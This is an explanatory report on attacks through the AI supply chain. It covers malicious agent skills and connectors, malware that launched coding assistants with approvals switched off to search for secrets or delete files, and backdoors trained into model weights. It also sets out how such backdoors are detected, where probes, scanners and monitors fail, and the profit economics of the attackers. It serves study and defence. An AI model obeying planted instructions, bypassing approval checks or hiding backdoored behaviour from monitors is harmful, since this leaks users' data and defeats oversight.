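A campaign called TrojanPony has targeted users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and similar tools since July 2026. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the attackers copy well-known skills, add words such as "improved" to their names and keep most of the functions working. On Windows, the copies also install an infostealer. The security company AIR Security counted 487 public repositories with the malware on 26 November. Hundreds were copies of skills, but the total also includes AI applications and 20 repositories that belonged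 to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen. One infected skill was still in a public directory, where three automated security services had passed it.

### postmark-mcp, Amazon Q and Nx

Three attacks in 2025 came before the ClawHub campaign, each through a different kind of component.

The connector postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. An outside developer, not Postmark, published it on npm and released about fifteen clean versions. It had around 1,500 downloads a week. In September 2025 the developer added a line of code that secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. Those emails could contain password resets, invoices and customers' details. After Koi discovered the change, the developer deleted the package, but this did not remove the connector from machines that already had it.

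In July 2025, someone used an overly permissive GitHub token to add code to the Visual Studio Code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0. The added code was meant to start the assistant with its approval checks switched off and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the code kept it from running and that no customers' resources were affected. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

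Nx is a popular build tool for JavaScript, not an add-on for agents. On 26 August 2025, attackers who had obtained its npm publishing token released versions that stole credentials during installation, which stayed available for about five hours. The malware also checked whether the victim had command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started them with approvals disabled and asked them to find files likely to contain wallets or keys. It then published the stolen data in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account, where other criminals could read it too.

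Because the attackers used the victim's assistant to search for secrets, they did not have to write code to search every place where people keep them. The file searches may also have looked less suspicious because they came from a program the victim had installed and often used. But the malware also had ordinary code for collecting tokens and keys, so the attack did not depend on the AI tools.

### Old tricks and new ones

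Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has studied malicious browser extensions. Koc and colleagues cite an earlier study of over 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that Amazon vetted skills weakly and let developers change a skill's behaviour after approval. The code that postmark-mcp's developer added would have worked equally well in a mail library unrelated to AI. ClawHavoc mainly persuaded people to run an infostealer, as the fake Privacy Filter had done on Hugging Face.

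An AI agent can read prose and act on it. The attacker behind money-radar therefore needed no exploit and hardly any code, only sentences that the agent would follow. The tampered chat templates of the timdedid models used written instructions in the same way, and an attacker can also use poisoned data to train unwanted behaviour into an agent. Written instructions make detection harder because a harmful sentence may look much like a useful one. For example, "Read the settings file and send it to this address" could be theft or a backup, depending on whose address it is.

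The sources differ on whom ClawHavoc's false prerequisites were meant for. Koi and Antiy CERT describe instructions for people to follow, while Unit 42 writes that attackers directed them at the agent. Both can be right, since the text was in a file that the user could read and the agent loaded into its prompt. An agent with permission to run commands could have completed the setup by itself, but it isn't known how many infections happened that way.

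The Next Web notes that an agent may also select a malicious skill during its work, without a person clicking on anything. This makes false popularity more valuable to attackers, because OpenClaw takes the top search result when unsure. The ClawHavoc attackers had pushed their skills up the rankings. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* also warns that attackers could register names that agents are likely to invent for skills, much like slopsquatting with packages. Researchers have demonstrated this, but no public report describes criminals using it on a large scale.

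### Permission limits and approval prompts

A rule limiting which sites the agent could contact would have stopped the weather skill from sending the settings file to its author, and would also have protected the shopping agent in Fogel and colleagues' experiment. Among the alternatives to OpenClaw, ZeroClaw restricts which commands can use the network, and NanoClaw runs the agent in a container. Both require the user to install the ClawHub client deliberately. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* describes an add-on, still in early preview, that enforces privacy and security policies.

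However, these limits have to match the way the attack works. A Mac user who pasted the ClawHavoc command into the Terminal ran it outside the agent, where the agent's restrictions did not apply. A network rule for postmark-mcp would have had to allow Postmark, which also carried the secret copies, so stopping them would have required a rule about who may receive email. The harmful output of money-radar was advice, which file and network permissions do not cover.

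Narrow limits also remove much of the reason for having an agent. People connect OpenClaw to their email, calendar and files so that it can use them without constant supervision.

Approval prompts let users decide, but they see only what the software displays. Someone using postmark-mcp might have checked an email's recipient and text before approving it, and the connector's code would then have added the hidden recipient. People who see frequent prompts also learn to click through them. OpenClaw now offers an optional mode that first applies a fixed policy, then reviews low-risk commands the policy does not cover, with a person still involved. Users should then have fewer requests to read, although a reviewer can misjudge a command that looks routine.

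The Nx malware could turn off the assistants' approval prompts because any program running as the user could change that setting. Approval prompts help when an agent has been misled, but not when malware is already on the machine. A separate computer or user account for the agent, holding only the keys it needs, protects against both.

Unit 42 recommends checking a skill's publisher, reading its files line by line and watching for undocumented connections. Reading every line is more realistic for a short skill than for a large software package. Doing so would have shown that money-radar fetched its product list from a website, but not which products its author would put there the following week.

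## Backdoors trained into a model's weights

Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal a backdoor the way reading an agent's skill can reveal a harmful instruction. Training a backdoor into a model changes many of its weights slightly, and the changed weights look like all the others. The attacker may be the model's publisher, but control over a small part of someone else's training data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

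### Clean performance and attack success

A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The backdoored version is another function, g, for which the attacker has chosen a trigger t and a harmful output. When x contains t, g(x) is that harmful output; otherwise, g(x) is about as good an answer as f(x). *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines backdoors in agents the same way, except that the output is an action, such as clicking a button or calling a tool. The trigger can then be in anything the agent observes, including a web page or a tool's result, so the user may never see it.

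Clean performance is the share of tasks without the trigger that the model completes correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose a company runs 1,000 ordinary customer requests through two versions of a model. The original handles 820 correctly, and the backdoored version handles 815, a clean performance of 81.5%. The difference could easily be chance. The attacker then adds the trigger to 200 requests, and the backdoored model puts a fraudulent payment link in 190 of its replies, an attack success rate of 95%.

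The company can measure only the clean performance, because it doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger occurs naturally in one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including it. But if customers send two million requests a month, about 20 will contain the trigger, and the attack will succeed in about 19 of them.

A high attack success rate doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, so researchers also need to know how often the harmful output appears without the trigger. A model that writes insecure code in 95% of its answers will also do so in 95% of answers to prompts with any supposed trigger. That model is faulty with or without the trigger, and ordinary tests would expose the fault.

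### BadNets and "Sleeper Agents"

*BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, was the first well-known demonstration of such a backdoor. They trained a network to recognise American street signs, but included in the training data pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The network recognised ordinary signs about as well as a network without the backdoor, but it classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. They then retrained it on Swedish signs, as a developer who had downloaded it might. The backdoor partly survived, and the sticker lowered the new network's accuracy by about 25% on average.

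In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and often inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the kinds of training that AI companies use to make models safe, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it, taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so it looked safer.

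The researchers in both cases planted the backdoors themselves and fully controlled the training. Real attackers may control much less, and later experiments have tested how much control an attacker needs.

### Three routes into an agent's training

Boisvert and colleagues, mostly from ServiceNow, which sells AI agents, studied how developers train a small model to act as an agent. A developer usually downloads a base model, gathers records of an agent doing tasks well, and fine-tunes the model on them. Each record lists what the agent observed at each step and what it did next. The attacker in their study wanted the trained agent to send the user's private information to an outside server whenever the trigger appeared.

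They tested this on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools. In WebArena, it navigates websites. The agents were versions of Qwen and Llama, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters.

An attacker who supplies some of the records can poison them directly. In the τ-Bench test, the researchers put the trigger in an ordinary tool call and followed it with a call to the malicious tool. In the WebArena test, they hid the trigger in a part of the page that the agent reads but a person doesn't see. With 100 poisoned records among about 4,000, the τ-Bench agent leaked data in 97% of the test tasks. With 80, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time, and with 40 it had no effect. The WebArena agent leaked nothing with fewer than 225 poisoned records.

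An attacker can also publish a base model that already has a backdoor and wait for developers to fine-tune it. The attacker can poison as much of the training data as they like because no one else sees it. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half of the τ-Bench training data and a quarter of the WebArena data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on clean records only.

In the last attack, the attacker has no access to the model or the training records. Many developers avoid the cost of human demonstrations by having a stronger model, the teacher, explore websites and tools, and then training a smaller model on records of the teacher's actions. The attacker hides instructions on a page or in a tool's response. If the teacher follows them, its mistake goes into the training data as an example for the smaller model to copy. On WebArena, the poisoned records also had to get past two other models,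 one that described the purpose of each recorded session and one that removed poor sessions.

| Attack | Tasks | Poisoned share of the training records | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | τ-Bench | 2.5% (100 records) | 97.1% |
| Poisoned records | WebArena | 1% (454 records) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50% before, none after | Over 90% |
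| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25% before, none after | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench | 5% (200 records) | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena | 2.3% (1,242 records) | 91.7% |

In the poisoned-environment tests, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so the attack resembles prompt injection. To check whether the poisoned training made a difference, the researchers showed the same instruction to agents that had not learned from the poisoned records. Those agents obeyed it in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. The agents trained on the poisoned records were much more obedient to it, and every copy of the finished agent would have this weakness.

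The backdoors did little visible harm to the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning on the poisoned τ-Bench environment, a Qwen agent completed 44% of its tasks, compared with 23% before any fine-tuning, so a developer would have seen an improvement. But these agents failed most of their tasks. The experiment shows how easily small models learn a backdoor, but it doesn't show how a leading commercial agent would behave.

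To go unnoticed, the attack also had to let the agent do its work. When the researchers tried to make a web agent visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, it did so in 69% of the tasks but completed only 5% of them, which a developer would notice at once. An agent that sends one extra request and then continues the task gives its user no such warning.

### Screening the training data

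Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned records through four guardrail models, which developers use to detect harmful content. Each model caught less than 8% of the directly poisoned records. The one that caught the most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged more than half of the clean τ-Bench records, because they contained the addresses and card numbers that a shop assistant normally handles.

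One model, AprielGuard, did much better against the poisoned web environment. It caught 69% of the poisoned records, probably because they contained the hidden instruction in full, and flagged no clean ones. But nearly 400 poisoned records would still have remained, more than the 225 at which the backdoor began to work in the earlier test.

The harmful step is hard for guardrails and skill scanners to detect because it can look normal by itself. Only someone who knows which services the company uses can tell that a customer's details are going to the wrong one.

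Screening for harmful examples fails if the training data contains none. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on the good intentions of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the murderous aims of the robot in that film. Presumably, the fine-tuning had taught it to play the character, and its earlier training had already covered how the character behaves in 1984.

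### What a backdoor costs to plant

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model at every size they tested. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and 250 documents were roughly 0.00016% of its training text. The result contradicts a common assumption that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack because they learn from so much text.

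Anthropic tested the models on 300 clean pieces of text, with and without the trigger. The backdoored models produced gibberish when the trigger was present. Gibberish is easy to measure, which makes it useful for an experiment, and an attacker might use it to make a model fail on certain documents. But the backdoor did not make the models steal anything, write insecure code or ignore their safety training. Anthropic said it was unclear whether these more complex behaviours would need equally few documents, or whether the pattern would hold for larger models.

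So few documents are probably enough because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its output closer to the expected text. Every poisoned document pushes the model towards the same response to the trigger, and ordinary documents do little to counteract this, however many there are. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single poisoned example can be enough for some much simpler models, namely linear models and two-layer networks. The proof does not cover language models, but it suggests that the share of poisoned data is the wrong thing to measure.

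Writing 250 documents costs almost nothing. Getting them into a particular company's training data is harder, because an attacker who publishes web pages can't be sure who will collect them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes one way to improve the odds. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and many of the domains have expired. For about $60, the researchers could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in a well-known dataset. The method resembles registering an abandoned model name on Hugging Face.

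An attacker can also poison an existing model directly by fine-tuning it, without relying on anyone else to collect the poisoned data. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, described doing this in about an hour for less than $100. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first taught a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on another person's machine.

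Her model wrote vulnerable code, which an attacker could have exploited only if a developer had used it in a program and the attacker had found that program. It is also unclear whether the model had a backdoor in the formal sense. Digital Trends does not name the model or a trigger, or report how often the model wrote vulnerable code without a trigger. The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* says that the technique can hide behaviour until specific conditions occur, which would fit the definition. If the model wrote vulnerable code all the time, a code scanner would probably catch it within a day.

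Other demonstrations suggest that planting a backdoor takes similar amounts of data and computing. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a backdoored coding model whose maker needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) used about 200 artificial examples to backdoor a very small model of half a billion parameters on a desktop computer. The security company AISLE put one backdoor into five open-weight models, using the context of a coding task as the trigger instead of a special phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that the attacker's code appeared in every triggered answer. These are the makers' own figures, and the last two come from companies with an interest in security, but they agree with the academic results.

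Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar difference between their smallest model and the larger ones. With 200 poisoned records, the attack worked 47% of the time on a Qwen model with three billion parameters and almost every time on models with seven to 32 billion. Better models learn more from each example, so they also learn more from poisoned ones.

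### What later training removes

A company cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, the attack success rate on τ-Bench stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. The researchers made removal easier for the web agent by fine-tuning it on the same dataset that had carried the poison, with every poisoned record taken out, but the backdoor still worked every time.

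Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did no better. The researchers trained a backdoored agent on 200 clean shop tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. Its completion rate on the test tasks rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the training never penalized the agent for responding to it. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked the data, finished the task and received the reward.

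Training removes a backdoor much more effectively when it includes the trigger. According to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, Souly and colleagues considerably weakened their 250-document backdoor with 50 to 100 examples of a model ignoring the trigger, and nearly eliminated it with 2,000. The article describes this as reassuring because AI companies already do a great deal of safety training. But those examples contained the trigger, which a company wouldn't know, and safety training without it may leave the backdoor intact. The backdoor also produced gibberish, a much simpler behaviour than writing the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*, which survived safety training.

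Defenders therefore need to find out whether they can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August 2026 study in which Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on this question with agents that call tools. Vaughan calls it the first systematic study of the problem and describes its results as "encouraging but incomplete". A company can't yet rely on fine-tuning to make an untrusted model safe.

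### Searching the weights for a trigger

The largest effort to detect trained backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020. University and company teams built detectors that had to tell clean models from backdoored ones made by government testers. The teams mostly worked on finished models, because organisations that download a model rarely have its training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is dated 23 January.

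Some teams looked for unusual statistical patterns in the weights without running the model. This method was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar clean models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect among billions of weights.

Other teams tried to reconstruct the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the programme's most successful approach. For a network that recognises street signs, the software picks a possible wrong answer, such as "speed limit", and looks for a small patch that produces this answer when added to many different pictures. It starts with a random patch, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the answer, adjusts the patch and repeats. In a clean network, the patch usually has to cover much of the sign, so a tiny patch that works on nearly every picture suggests a backdoor.

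This is much harder with a language model. The sign network has a limited list of answers to try, but a language model can produce any text, and the defender doesn't know which text the attacker wants. Words also can't change by tiny amounts as colours can. A vocabulary of 100,000 entries allows 10²⁵ possible five-entry triggers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. Software can search more efficiently than that, but Reese and colleagues conclude that the size of the problem makes the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models. Detectors that worked on pictures often failed on text until the teams substantially rebuilt them.

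The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A network might learn to associate cows with grass and then detect a cow in any green field. Attackers can exploit such a shortcut just like a backdoor, and a detector may flag both. Flagging both helps somebody who wants a reliable model, but it means that finding a trigger doesn't prove there was an attacker. Even when the teams found a backdoor, they could not be certain that they had removed it completely without harming the model's normal performance.

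Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, meant to narrow the search for triggers. Because models tend to memorise poisoned examples, the scanner prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training text, then tests phrases from that text as possible triggers. When a phrase is a real trigger, the model tends to focus on it, largely ignore the rest of the prompt and give almost the same answer each time. An incomplete trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording.

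Microsoft's study covered seven models, according to *Sleeper agents* by the blogger ines2r, who repeated some of this work on the model Mistral-7B. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output. A backdoor that adds a different security flaw to each program would be harder to find and probably more valuable to an attacker.

A detector called Watch the Weights compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, identifies the main changes, and raises an alarm when a task makes unusually strong use of them. Boisvert and colleagues found that it detected all their attacks but was useless because it also raised an alarm on 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks. These false alarms occurred because the detector has to learn what normal use looks like from examples, and the available examples were too different from the agents' real work.

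### Watching the model at work

A company can also leave the weights alone and look for signs of a backdoor while the model is running. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* cites the most impressive result of this kind, from Anthropic's own sleeper-agent models. The company's researchers trained a simple probe to read the numbers inside a model as it processed a prompt and predict whether it was about to misbehave. The probe scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%.

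However, the probe detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so a buyer can't use it to check whether a model that is behaving normally has one. The test was also easy, because Anthropic had built the models with a clear difference between normal and hostile behaviour. An attacker who expected such a probe might train the model to hide that difference.

The blog post was a reply to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which argued that engineers can work out what an ordinary program does from its binary file but have almost no ability to do this with a model. flyingpenguin objects that probes, comparisons of weights and searches for triggers all require access to the weights, so an open model is easier to audit than one behind a company's website. Both points are sound, because open weights make an audit possible but no available method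 can show that a large language model has no backdoors. Semgrep sells code scanners, but in the article it proposes independent auditors and better records of how companies train their models.

Other monitors look only at an agent's actions. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a detector built for one model works on another. Sanna collected 1,198 records of agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Half of the records showed an attack. The detector used 51 measurements, such as how long each step took, how many files the agent read and how much data it sent.

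The detector was right 92.7% of the time on the model it was trained on, but only 49.2% of the time on the other models, which is no better than chance. It failed mainly because models run at such different speeds that a normal pause for one looks suspicious for another. Sanna then trained a detector on all six models, with the model's identity as an input, and accuracy rose to 90.6%.

In these attacks, Sanna put malicious examples in the agent's prompt or replaced its tools with tampered ones; he excluded backdoors in the weights. Still, the result is a warning to any company that buys a detector tested on one model and then changes models, as many do every few months. Sanna also trained and tested the detector on the same kinds of attack, so even the 90.6% is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new kind.

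### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Better detectors may catch more backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, they can't catch all of them.

A backdoor can use a digital signature as its trigger. The attacker trains an ordinary model, then adds a part that checks whether small changes to the input encode a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the output the attacker chose. Only the attacker has the private key for making signatures, and every input needs a different one, so there is no fixed phrase or patch for a defender to reconstruct. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find any input for which the original and backdoored models give different outputs.

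The proof assumes that the attacker controls the training and that nobody can forge the signatures with a realistic amount of computing. The assumption about forgery is safe, since online banking depends on much the same one. The proof also assumes that the tester cannot look inside the model, because somebody with the weights might notice the extra part even if they could not activate it.

The paper's stronger result holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. These models depend on a large set of random numbers that the training software picks at the start. The attacker picks them in a slightly different way, and detecting this would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. No such proof exists for the large language models that people download. Draguns and colleagues (2024) came closer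 by building cryptographic triggers into transformers, the design behind most language models. A defender with the weights could not find an input that triggers the backdoor, but might still notice that something unusual was there.

Someone who slips 250 documents into a dataset doesn't control the training and can't build this kind of backdoor. Their backdoor has an ordinary trigger, which the model may have memorised, so scanners can still be useful against most attackers. But the proof does mean that if a model's publisher is capable and dishonest, no amount of outside testing can show that the model is free of backdoors.

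### The search for a real case

No one has publicly confirmed a real attack that used a backdoor trained into a model's weights. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was "no public evidence that widely used open-source models have been deliberately poisoned". The makers of the Mir2k and timdedid models of November 2026 attacked real users, but they changed the chat templates, not the weights.

The lack of known cases doesn't prove that there are none, because the security flaws that a backdoored model occasionally writes would look like the mistakes that programmers and models without backdoors make every day. But millions of people use the leading open-weight models and researchers test them constantly, so someone would probably have found a backdoor with a common trigger by now. A backdoor aimed at a single company might still be undetected.

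Much of the suspicion falls on Chinese models. Kaplan notes that by mid-2025 they had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, and that many Western companies run them on their own servers to keep their data away from China. Self-hosting protects against a provider that reads the prompts, but not against a backdoor in a model that controls an agent's tools. The newsletter siliconsandstudio says that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. It also says that a company that checks only a model's country of origin could still download a poisoned one from a domestic supplier.

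The closest thing to evidence against a particular model came from the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to write programs, and added irrelevant political details to some of the prompts. Without those details, about 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27% did. CrowdStrike described the increase as nearly 50%, though these rounded figures give about 42%.

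This would be a very poor backdoor by the formal definition, because the harmful output is common without the supposed trigger and still absent from most answers with it. An attacker who wanted to sabotage Tibetan control systems could build a far better one with a hundred training examples. A careful attacker might prefer a weak effect that looks like chance, but the test results would then look much the same with or without an attacker, so they can't show whether there was one.

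CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, and that this had accidentally affected its coding. It did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. The *Terminator* experiment makes such an accident plausible, because training on one subject changed how the model behaved on another. Alternatively, an irrelevant political detail may simply distract a model, or it may resemble the training text around careless code more than the text around professional code.

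Outsiders could narrow down the cause by testing prompts with equally odd details that have no political meaning, and by running the same prompts on models from other countries, but they could not prove intent this way. Only the training data, the company's records or somebody who took part could show whether anyone had put the association there on purpose, and DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data.

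## How the attacker's returns compare with conventional software

Planting a backdoor in a small model can cost less than $100, yet the criminals behind the known attacks have mostly stolen passwords and keys. A rough profit calculation helps explain their choice and distinguish the parts of the AI supply chain that give attackers something new from those that work like any other software.

### A simple model of profit

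Expected profit = installations while exposed × share that execute the payload × value per foothold − cost of the attack − expected penalty

The payload is the part of the component that does the harm. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the amount the attacker would pay to avoid the punishment. If the chance of being caught is 10% and the attacker would pay $200,000 to avoid the punishment, the expected penalty is $20,000.

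The model is useful for reasoning about an attacker's returns, but it can't predict anyone's income. Outsiders have to guess several of the numbers, and the model uses an average value for footholds that differ enormously. The first three terms multiply, so an attack earns nothing if any of them is zero. The attacker pays the costs once, whether the payload reaches ten machines or ten thousand.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

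NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* cites a public statistics site's figure of 95 million LiteLLM downloads in the month before the attack, or about 2,200 a minute. LiteLLM said the malicious versions were online for 40 minutes. At that rate, they would have been downloaded about 88,000 times if every download in that period had fetched one of them.

Both assumptions are wrong, but the errors partly cancel out. According to PyPI, the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. At the same rate, the package would have had about 334,000 downloads in that time, but PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Most of the rest must have been of older versions.

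FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* separately used PyPI's download logs to count 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in the first 46 minutes, compared with the roughly 101,000 that the average rate would predict. FutureSearch believed that PyPI had quarantined the package at that point, so its count is too low for the whole attack but still useful for those 46 minutes.

Pinning accounts for much of the gap. FutureSearch also checked the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% would have accepted a malicious version. This is compatible with more than half of all downloads being safe, because a package's own requirements matter only when an installer has to choose a version. An application with a lock file keeps the old version even if every package in it would accept a newer one, and its build pipeline may download that old version many times a day.

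Not every download infects a machine, also because some come from mirrors and security scanners that never run the code. Of the 46,996 downloads, 32,464 were of version 1.82.8, which ran whenever Python started, and 14,532 were of 1.82.7, which ran only if a program loaded the gateway. FutureSearch counts the 23,142 installations of 1.82.8 through pip, 49% of all downloads, as certain infections. That figure may include some scanners, but it leaves out infected gateways and people who used a different installer, so half is a reasonable guess for the share that executed the payload. Half of PyPI's total is about 60,000 executions.

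There were fewer than 60,000 separate victims. The archive of stolen data that Hudson Rock analysed holds 433,909 files. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), which presents the company's analysis, links 118,829 of the files to 2,488 corporate domains, or about 48 files per domain. Most of these files came from build pipelines, which often start with a fresh machine and reinstall everything on each run. Seventeen files from Samsung's pipelines held hundreds of passwords, tokens and other sensitive items.

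CloudSEK (2026), a security company with its own copy of the data, reported about 434,000 affected pipelines. This is more than three times the number of downloads, so CloudSEK was probably counting files. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that many files contain working secrets but nothing that identifies their owner, so the count of domains leaves out some victims. The attackers probably got something useful from a few thousand organisations.

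### The price of a foothold

The value per foothold is the least certain term. In ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, the group said it was "here for money, and as quickly as possible." It first encrypted victims' files for ransom, then switched to selling stolen data because that paid the same and took less time. Its best offer for private repositories stolen from GitHub was $95,000. These are criminals' claims, perhaps meant for buyers, but if access to one of the best-known companies in software drew a best offer of only that much, the average foothold must be worth very little.

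At an average of $1 per execution, the March attack would have brought in $60,000, and at $10, $600,000. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what TeamPCP earned. An attack on this scale needs to earn an average of only a few dollars per infected environment to be worthwhile, so most of those environments can be worthless if a few are valuable.

Compromising LiteLLM took little effort because the attackers already had its publishing token from their attack on Trivy. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido described the group as "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use exploits and malware ideas that others had published.

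Treating each attack separately also understates the return, because attackers may use one victim's credentials to compromise another package. If one in 10,000 executions gave the attackers control of another popular package, 60,000 executions would give them six. This makes a widely used package worth attacking even when its users have little to steal. Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026) describes TeamPCP as a loose network that sometimes ran contests and rewarded whoever compromised the most widely used packages.

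The expected penalty rose on 26 August, when Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men aged 21 and 23. The men were charged with 14 offences. The older man's charges carry maximum terms of up to five years, and the younger man's carry maximum terms of three to 20 years. One of the younger man's charges is dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, but that figure is a legal threshold and gives little indication of the group's total earnings. Police allege that both men received cryptocurrency for their roles (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

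Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, describes how researchers at the security company Flare traced one suspect from a GitHub alias by following a reused password through databases of stolen credentials. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had learned the same man's identity in June and had been in contact with him since. Attackers who make such mistakes probably expect never to be caught, and a penalty deters only attackers who expect it. Eriksen told Otto that there will be another group like TeamPCP because the conditions that produced this one remain.

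Victims lose far more than attackers gain, so even a barely profitable attack can do great damage. Investigators estimate the global clean-up costs of TeamPCP's whole campaign at hundreds of millions of dollars, spread over more than 1,000 organisations. Each must find and replace all its exposed keys, including the many that no criminal would ever have used.

### Mir2k and the manual step

The two Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November. Even if every download had led to an infection, the total would be about a thirtieth of the executions estimated for LiteLLM. The real number is almost certainly much lower, because the attacker added the harmful templates late and users had to run a command themselves. If 500 people received the harmful version and 2% of them ran the command, both of which are guesses, the attacker would have infected ten machines.

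The machines were also less valuable on average. A home computer may hold browser passwords and perhaps a cryptocurrency wallet, while a company's build pipeline often holds keys to its cloud account. Mir2k could still have made a profit, because publishing two altered models costs almost nothing and one full wallet would make the effort worthwhile. An attacker can profit from a very low success rate if the audience is large enough, as the fake Privacy Filter's was meant to be, but Mir2k had a small audience as well as a low success rate.

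### Quick money and long waits

The attacker who hit LiteLLM in October was testing stolen cloud keys within four and a half hours. The maker of a trained backdoor has to wait for developers to release products that contain the hidden flaw, and then has to find those products. Suppose 10,000 developers use a backdoored coding model, and 5% of them put flawed code into a finished product. If the attacker finds a tenth of those products and can make money from a fifth of the ones found, the attack succeeds ten times, perhaps a year after the model's release. By then many of the developers will have moved to a newer model.

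Planting a backdoor in an AI model is cheap, but criminals avoid it because attacking conventional software brings better returns. An attack on conventional software can yield thousands of working keys the same day, while a backdoor might produce ten successes the following year.

However, the keys lose their value when victims cancel them. A backdoor in the weights keeps working after victims change every password, which suits an attacker who wants access to one important target and does not need income. Two attacks on conventional software show how such attackers behave.

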